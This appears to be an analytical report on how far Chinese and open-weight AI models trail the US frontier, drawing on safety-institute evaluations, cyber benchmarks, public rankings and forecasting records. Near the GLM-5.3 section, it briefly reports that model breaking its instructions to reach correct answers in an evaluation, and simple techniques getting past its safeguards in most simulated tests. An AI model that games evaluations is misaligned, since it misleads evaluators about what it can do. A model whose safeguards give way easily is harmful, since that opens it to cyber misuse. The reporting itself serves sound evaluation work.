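To measure a lag, testers give the new model and a series of older frontier models the same tasks. They find the earliest frontier model that did equally well and count the months between the two release dates. A model from June 2026 that matches one from December 2025 has a lag of six months. Testers can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the gap in months between the lines, which makes the result depend less on any single release.

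CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score before it makes the comparison. Its method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

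p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the recorded results. For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

The formula has a convenient consequence for the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities, however hard the task is. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds:

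ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460. This means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^1.15). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1, V4's odds would be 1 to 14, or a success rate of about 7 percent. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time, V4 would succeed 39 percent of the time, and on one that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, 88 percent. Someone who gives two models only easy tasks can therefore barely notice a large gap between them.

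The ratio applies to single tasks. Averages over a benchmark differ by less, because they include tasks that both models always solve and tasks that neither can. On CAISI's hardest cyber benchmark, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of tasks and V4 an estimated 32 percent, an odds ratio of about five. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, although many models are much better at some subjects than others.

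### CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, in November 2025, the month it was released. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, K2 Thinking solved 56.2 percent, V3.1 solved 54.8 and GPT-5 solved 63.0. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, the gain over V3.1 was larger (50.5 percent against 36.7), but GPT-5 scored 65.6. K2 Thinking did best in mathematics, and it beat GPT-5 by 93.1 percent to 91.8 on problems from a Stanford student competition. CAISI did not estimate a time lag from these results.

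CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and found V4 similar in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
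| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. Most of the gap came from cyber tasks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. Another reasonable weighting would have given a shorter lag.

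The choice of tests affects these results much more than statistical error does. If GPT-5 was at V4's level in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 was 460 points higher in April 2026, the American frontier rose by about 58 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals about half a month of progress. The results from DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks and from CAISI's differ by six months.

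One criticism of CAISI's result is that some of the evidence is private to the US government. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and outsiders cannot check the tasks for errors or for features that happen to suit American models. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers controls on chip exports to China. In CAISI's defense, developers can train on any test they can read, deliberately or by collecting it from the web, so keeping the questions private is the best protection against contaminated scores. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

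The criticism is weaker because the lag doesn't depend on PortBench alone. V4 was also well behind on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation created, not the government, and on the cyber benchmark, which CAISI built from challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University. CAISI could resolve more of the doubt by letting an allied institute inspect PortBench.

By July the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 19 points below it on PortBench. It was roughly level with V4 on both.

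For the mathematics problems in these tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A tester who didn't use the prompt could have underrated the model by more than the difference between most leading models on those tests.

### AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026 UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

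The analysis has two parts. The first has 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, with five attempts per task. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for someone with one to three years of experience, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

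In the second part, models try to attack a simulated company network without human help. The main simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 and was already behind the cyber frontier when it was released. V4 was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this network, so the range in AISI's headline fits GLM-5.2 better than V4.

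Clark reads the larger gap on long tasks as a sign that open-weight models can look strong without generalizing as well as closed ones. AISI is more cautious. It has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and when an attempt stalls, it cannot tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. Short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 both always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with V4. Someone could therefore run V4 about 45 times on such a task for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. Repeated attempts would not help with a step V4 can never complete, but they could make up for a good deal of unreliability.

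AISI lists several limits of its tests. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results cover only cyber skills, and they compare open-weight models with the closed frontier only up to February 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. It was still unclear whether open-weight models could match those jumps as quickly.

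### Kimi K3 on exploits and networks

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that same month, and the two institutes tested it together before its weights were public. They could run only a few cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. One was ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets toward a working attack on each. The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

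The table combines results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with two details from press accounts. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives the American models' average score on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 never achieved full code execution.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
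|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (two best models) |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had led the open-weight models, and clearly worse than the best American models. Its single complete attack shows that it could break into a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it initial access, but one success is weak evidence of how often it could do so. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 percent of the time.

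The institutes did not estimate K3's lag in months, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability only on ExploitBench. CAISI's earlier report allows a rough comparison, listing ExploitBench scores of 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38 percent for Opus 4.8. It is rough because GLM-5.2's score differs by a few points between the two reports. The comparison suggests that K3 had not caught up with GPT-5.5, which was three months older, on this kind of task.

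It is uncertain why a strong programming model was this weak at exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be a reason. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5 refuses such tasks, K3 would have had few examples to learn from. Alternatively, Moonshot may have trained K3 little on security work, or exploits may require longer reasoning than the coding tasks K3 was good at.

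For ordinary users without special access, the practical gap between these models and the American ones may be smaller than the difference in scores, because the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting a task. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions but never refused during ten exploit tasks that did not state a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

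### Had K3 caught up?

Public rankings gave a very different impression of K3. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and just ahead of Opus 4.8 (56). K3 also came first in Arena's front-end coding test. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), took this to mean that K3 had caught up with the models that had been America's best only weeks earlier.

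Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, and that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

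The Intelligence Index supports that figure under the safety institutes' matching rule. Fable 5 took first place on June 9 with a four-point lead, which implies that no other model then on the index had scored above 56. Fable 5 was therefore the first to reach K3's score of 57, five weeks before K3 did. But the result is fragile, because K3 scored only one point above Opus 4.8. It also leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 but did not release to the public. Counting it would make the lag at least three months.

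In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, estimates that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models and most likely about six. He bases this partly on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A preliminary, unofficial calculation put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the index, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX. K3 was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so by this measure it was a normal step for a Chinese developer.

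Mowshowitz also cites two other people's estimates. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind, though other parts of its training were closer. Dean Ball of OpenAI found K3 about as good in coding sessions as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. Both are more impressions than measurements, but they agree fairly well with the Epoch figure.

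If Moonshot tuned K3 to the tests, as Clark suspected, that would explain why K3 ranked higher on public benchmarks than elsewhere. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, although Moonshot itself rated Sol higher overall. Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum effort on every test, which uses more computation than most people would pay for in everyday work.

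A composite score can hide weaknesses too. Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered 46 percent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, up from 33 percent for Kimi K2.6. But on the questions it did not get right, K3 gave a wrong answer 51 percent of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 39 percent for K2.6.

A similar disagreement had occurred over DeepSeek V4. CAISI found that it trailed the leading models by eight months, but scores published the week CAISI finished its report suggested a closer race. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 a score of 52 against 60 for GPT-5.5, and showed two other Chinese models at 54, three points below the best from Google and Anthropic.

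On the whole, the evidence favors Mowshowitz's estimate for K3's general ability. The case for a gap of weeks depends on public benchmarks, which are the easiest to prepare for, and the government tests found K3 far behind on exploits. But the government tests covered one narrow field, and K3 may well have been less than six months behind in ordinary programming.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability when progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz says that "the months are denser now", meaning that more happens in each of them. A country could halve its lag while its models remain just as far behind the other country's in what they can do.

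### The index changes and K3.1 Pro falls

In October 2026 Moonshot's successor model, K3.1 Pro, entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place. Within about a week Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 of the index with version 5, and K3.1 Pro dropped to ninth. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the new version uses private questions or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, counting K3.1 Pro as open-weight. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights on November 4.

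The model had not changed, so the fall came entirely from the change in the test. Such a fall would be expected if Moonshot had tuned K3.1 Pro to well-known benchmarks, as Clark suspected of K3. However, the new version of the test also changed the mix of subjects. The physicist Stephen Hsu offered another explanation, which Pearl also reports. He said that American models are better at mathematics and science, and that the Chinese developers he had spoken to had not prioritized those subjects.

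Earlier results give Hsu's explanation some support. The extra training that produced K3.1 Pro greatly improved its results on command-line tasks but barely changed them on research physics. Such a model would rank lower on an index that gives more weight to difficult science, even if nobody had tuned the model to particular tests. Artificial Analysis could separate the two explanations by comparing each model's scores on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty. If K3.1 Pro's scores fell much more than other models' on the private questions, tuning or contamination would be the more likely cause.

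Private questions prevent a model from remembering the answers, but a model trained heavily on similar tasks will still do better on the test than in unfamiliar work. The choice between public and private questions can still matter a lot. In CAISI's tests, V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming benchmark and 34 points behind on the private one. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, though, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of programming.

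### GLM-5.3, the most tested model of the autumn

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has been tested by others more since August than any other model from an unexpected developer. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it ranked second, behind Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an independent set of difficult software projects. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. GLM-5.3's higher rank supports Z.ai's claim that additional post-training improved the model.

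Most of the testers focused on GLM-5.3's cyber skills. CAISI concluded on September 17 that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's researchers found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

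*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent, Mythos Preview on 6 percent, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on none. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger of an open one, but the direction of its finding agrees with CAISI's.

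Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in a separate evaluation the model broke its instructions to reach some correct answers. A tester who looked only at the final answers would have overrated it.

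Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 appeared, so Anthropic's two tests imply a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag using Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, on which GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested exploit building, the skill in which GLM-5.3 had improved most, while Epoch's index combines several kinds of cyber test. The best American models had also moved well past Mythos Preview by July, averaging 76 percent on ExploitBench compared with the 57 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

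## Why did analysts and forecasters miss them?

By the time DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, it had been publishing its models and methods for more than a year, and the Western press had written about them. US technology stocks still plunged a week later, and the New York Times published a podcast episode called "How DeepSeek Caught Us All Off Guard".

### What was public before R1

| Date | What anyone could have learned |
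|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang Wenfeng tells 36Kr that High-Flyer will build large models. It holds about 10,000 A100 chips. |
| October to December 2023 | DeepSeek starts to share research on X and YouTube and releases its first general-purpose open model. |
| February 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* introduces GRPO, the training method later used for R1. |
| May 2024 | V2's low price forces ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to cut theirs. |
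| June 2024 | DeepSeek releases Coder V2, a strong programming model. |
| July 2024 | In a second interview, Liang says the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the main obstacle is the chip ban. |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of its reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, to the public. |
| December 2024 | The V3 report describes the model's design, its 2,048 chips and the $5.6 million training run. |

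In Institutional Investor, the consultant Angelo Calvello counts more than ten DeepSeek papers from before January 2025. He also quotes a mid-2024 Bloomberg column that contained nearly everything that later alarmed investors. It said that DeepSeek's Coder V2 had impressed programmers around the world, and that its developers claimed to beat competitors at a fraction of the cost despite American limits on chips.

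Such signals are easier to spot in hindsight. DeepSeek was one of seven Chinese startups building large models in 2024, and nobody outside the company could have known that its next model would match OpenAI's o1. But anyone who tried the November preview could see, two months before that model came out, that DeepSeek could build a reasoning model.

### Who was surprised, and by what

Specialists already rated DeepSeek highly. In 2024 the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis said the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and the introduction to an English translation of Liang's second interview called DeepSeek the Chinese lab to watch. Some still underestimated how soon it would approach the frontier, which is presumably why Jeffrey Ding said he was among those who "got this wrong".

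In the July interview, Liang said that V2's innovations were quite ordinary by American standards, and that Silicon Valley was startled because a Chinese company had produced them.

General technology analysts knew less about the company, and some looked for a political motive. *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) reports that analysts called that month's Chinese releases "coordinated psyops" against Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure. Ray Wang of Constellation Research told Lim that "you can't get to AGI this way". The dates don't support the psyops theory, because MiniMax released its new model about a week before Stargate was announced, and R1 came out the day before the announcement.

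Investors reacted mainly to the cost, although the $5.6 million figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week when technology stocks fell on January 27. The stocks lost nearly $1 trillion that day, $600 billion of it from Nvidia, according to Jiang, Cao and colleagues in *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative*. The new development was the rise of DeepSeek's phone app to the top of Apple's US download chart.

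### Testing the explanations

Many forecasters worked from lists of company names. In December 2024, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked who would lead Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, the following November. The choices were the five leading labs and "Another organization". Mousterou (2025) noted that a similar market on the betting site Polymarket put "Other" at 2 percent on January 3, and suggested that this category might hold the future leaders, including DeepSeek. Even RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), which was specifically about China, gave Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu as examples but not DeepSeek.

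However, all three questions allowed for unnamed companies, so people could still bet on DeepSeek despite the lists. Bettors on the first two questions were also right that no unnamed company would finish first. The lists probably had their effect earlier, by giving people no reason to look DeepSeek up.

Many people also believed that compute alone decides rank. Calvello repeats a story about the head of a prominent AI company who told a private dinner that his advantage was having raised billions more than his competitors. The belief persisted after R1. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in the specialist newsletter Interconnects, still described it as surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had.

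DeepSeek is a poor example of success without compute, though, because it began with more advanced chips than almost any other Chinese company outside the technology giants. Observers underestimated both its efficiency and its hardware, but they could have learned about the hardware by reading about High-Flyer.

Language and distance explain less. Liang's two interviews, the best source on DeepSeek's goals and funding, appeared in Chinese, and an English translation of the second took about four months to appear. But DeepSeek's papers were in English, its models were free to download, and programmers were praising them on Reddit by mid-2024. Someone who read only English could have judged what DeepSeek had built, even if they couldn't tell why it had built it.

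There is stronger evidence that analysts trusted export controls too much. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* recalls predictions that the controls would bring "annihilation" to China's advanced technology sector. Its author, who once worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, blames people who judged China's prospects only by its access to Nvidia's chips. The article accepts that the controls widened the gap in compute in the short term. But analysts were wrong to expect them to work at once, because High-Flyer already owned A100s and H800s remained legal to export to China until October 2023.

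The article goes too far when it calls China's rise inevitable. It cites a national plan from 2017, technical education, patents and close ties between the state, universities and companies. These factors might have led a forecaster to expect a strong Chinese model at some point, probably from Baidu, Alibaba or a university spin-off, but they gave no reason to expect one from a hedge fund.

The timing of the market shock best fits the idea that people watched products rather than papers. For most of 2024, DeepSeek had no consumer app and no share price to draw attention. Investors ignored the V3 report and reacted when the app became popular. But AI companies and stock analysts do read competitors' research, as Calvello notes. The price war of May 2024 also complicates this explanation because it was about a product, though one for Chinese software developers that few American investors used.

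### Forecasts on record

Few people wrote down forecasts precise enough to score. Outside the question platforms, the clearest come from the security company Recorded Future (2025) and the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field that grades its own predictions, most recently in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). On Polymarket, one of the question platforms, bettors were still trading on *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* in 2026.

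| Forecast | Made | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | October 2024 to January 2025 | 30% at the close | Yes, R1 ranked third on January 23, 2025 |
| Open-source model beats o1 on a range of reasoning tests (State of AI Report) | October 2024 | None given | Yes, narrowly |
| Company outside the five leading labs ranks first in November 2025 (Good Judgment Open) | December 2024 to November 2025 | 0% at the close | No, Google did |
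| China stays a close second overall but leads at times or in some sectors (Recorded Future) | May 2025 | "Likely" and "possibly" | Right so far |
| Chinese lab overtakes the US on a major leaderboard (State of AI Report) | October 2025 | None given | Disputed |
| Chinese company ranks first on Arena at the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | May 2026 | 8% | Open until December 31 |

The RAND question is the best test because it had a probability and a clear answer. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

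(1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. One participant's forecast of 4 percent would have scored 0.92.

The crowd reacted slowly to news, which is stronger evidence of carelessness than one bad score, since events with a 30 percent probability happen three times in ten. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows a consensus of 24 percent around November 23, three days after DeepSeek's reasoning preview, which was 3 points lower than at the end of October. The consensus then rose by only 6 points before the question closed, despite the releases of V3 and R1. The 88 participants made 231 forecasts, fewer than three each on average, so many had probably stopped following the question.

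The State of AI Report's forecast about o1 was narrowly correct. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2, a difference of less than one question on a 30-question exam. The forecast did not name a developer. Of the report's 69 graded predictions since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

State of AI Report's 2025 prediction about China is harder to score. The report counts it as correct because Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking. But *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, an essay State of AI Report published before K3, said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the lead should cover broad ability. By that standard, K3 did not fulfill the prediction.

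Forecasters would have done better with simple trends than with most of these questions. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It put the average lag for the best open-weight models from any country at four months in 2026. Someone who knew only these two averages would have expected the best Chinese model of July 2026 to match an American model from between December 2025 and March 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that K3 was about six months behind falls within that range. Forecasters could not have used these trends to single out Moonshot, but they could have used them without having the right company on a list.

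### Why Kimi K3 still surprised people

By July 2026 there had been eighteen months of warnings, several of them about Moonshot. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) reported that the company's K2 Thinking model had revived talk of a "DeepSeek moment" in November 2025. RADII's *Beijing-Based Moonshot AI Just Left DeepSeek in the Dust With New Launch* said that such releases no longer shocked anyone. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor acknowledged that it had built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual survey of AI, then concluded that the US-China performance gap had "effectively closed".

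K3 nevertheless arrived sooner than some prominent people expected. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reports that many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, thought a Chinese lab would need another six months to approach the best American models. Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. Whether these forecasts were wrong depends on what "approach" means. K3 was close to the American models on public rankings, but if it was in fact six months behind them, the forecasts were much more accurate than they seem.

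K3 surprised people partly because DeepSeek's R1 had led them to expect Chinese models to be cheap and somewhat worse than American ones. K3 competed with the American models on quality, and Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for it, about 17 times the price of DeepSeek V4 though still well below Fable 5's $50.

The warnings were also less specific than they seem. Stanford HAI based its conclusion partly on Arena scores, which gave Anthropic's best model 1,503 points in March and Alibaba's 1,449. On Arena's scale, that gap means users would choose Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. A small preference in everyday conversations is weak evidence about difficult work, so a skeptic could reasonably discount it. Doubleword's *Prediction* compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by an average of just under five months, a gap that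 had hardly changed. The trend was clearer in coding, the area of K3's most celebrated result, where the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two.

Political timing made the release more dramatic. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) noted that the US government had withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month earlier, and Moonshot announced K3 on the eve of a speech by Xi Jinping at an AI conference in Shanghai. Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026) reported that the research company GlobalData found influential commentators talked more about America's position than about what K3 could do. The model's origin was again a large part of their surprise.

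### Was it an overreaction?

The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one DeepSeek had caused, O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, reported. Much of the excitement began with Arena's coding ranking, where K3 had 1,679 points and Fable 5 had 1,631. The same formula turns that lead into a probability:

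1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.57

By these scores, users would prefer K3's work about 57 percent of the time. Alberto points out in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* that the widely shared chart of the scores started its axis at 1,450, which made the lead look much larger. Yet in the same article, Alberto announced that China's lag was now "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days". scaling01 found that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list.

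Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that some developers and technology commentators in China also had doubts about K3, even as Chinese officials embraced it as proof of homegrown innovation.

The falls in share prices are weak evidence of what investors thought of K3, because chip stocks were already dropping. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, lost 7 percent the day after K3's release despite having reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. *Frontier AI & The Kimi Delusion* (Cuofano, 2026) praised the model and argued that the market had misread it. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that analysts still expected demand for compute to grow.

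Experience since R1 supports them. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips, but by July 2026 Nvidia was the world's most valuable company, apart from a brief spell behind Apple that week. Those investors had much less reason to change their minds about Nvidia than about DeepSeek, where they had good reason.

The case for an overreaction is weaker for companies that competed directly with K3. Even Moorhead thought it would threaten the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The steep fall in Z.ai's shares also fits this, although the company had other troubles at the time. Its investors had reason to worry if K3 was better than Z.ai's models, even if it wasn't the best in the world.

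## How could forecasters and safety bodies watch more widely?

Most watchlists name specific developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the testing organization's first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR needed those companies' cooperation to see unreleased models and private information, so it would have struggled to do this work without a short list.

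Lists of leading developers go out of date. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, assesses what it calls China's seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). It omits Xiaomi, although three months before the report the phone and car maker had tested a model that, according to Xiaomi, topped OpenRouter's usage ranking. It also omits ByteDance, although the introduction mentions that company's latest release.

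The alternative is a list of criteria. A forecaster decides in advance which signs matter, such as a large purchase of chips or a high test score, and adds any organization that shows them, whether it is a bank, a university or a ministry. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page sets out rules of this kind for a database of AI models. A model is notable if it meets any of these conditions:

- It has over 5,000 citations.
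- Its training compute cost more than $1 million, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher.
- It has over a million monthly users.
- It was the best model at a task of genuine interest.
- It has comparable historical significance, or Epoch's staff judge it equally notable.

A criterion based on training compute can also miss important developers. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The list included one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which few people would have thought of as an AI developer. But it included none from DeepSeek, which had shaken the stock market, because DeepSeek's V3 had needed only about a third as many operations.

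### Seven signs and how they fail

The timings in this table are rough, and they come from a few cases, mainly DeepSeek, Ubiquant and Xiaomi.

| Sign | Who can see it | How early | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud contracts | Suppliers, cloud companies, export officials | Up to two or three years before a strong model | Many owners use their chips for something else |
| Technical papers | Anyone | About a year | Secretive firms publish nothing |
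| Hiring | Competitors, recruiters, readers of job advertisements | Months to years | Unknown graduates attract no attention |
| Funding | Investors, company registries, the press | Months to years | A rich parent company needs no investors |
| Government registrations | The regulator, and the public if it publishes them | Shortly before launch | Models for internal use never appear |
| Downloads and usage | Hosting sites and their visitors | After release | Free offers inflate the numbers |
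| Test scores | Anyone with access to the model | At preview or release | The model may have seen the answers |

Large chip holdings give the earliest warning. High-Flyer had its A100s more than two years before R1. But XTX Markets has even more chips and uses them for trading, so tracking chips alone would produce many false alarms.

They would also miss developers that start from someone else's model, because further training can use too few chips for somebody looking for large clusters to notice. The newsletter article *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that Harvey, a legal software company, built a model called Tenet by further training Kimi K3 on roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. That is about 216,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3 on much slower chips. Harvey says the training nearly doubled the share of tasks completed on its own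 legal benchmark.

Papers are the best of the free signs. DeepSeek published GRPO 11 months before R1, and Ubiquant's researchers published *Logic-RL* about 11 months before IQuest-Coder. For a reader who had flagged both firms, DeepSeek would have been a great success, but Ubiquant would have been partly a false alarm once IQuestLab corrected its score. Such papers are less useful as a sign today because so many groups have since trained models with GRPO.

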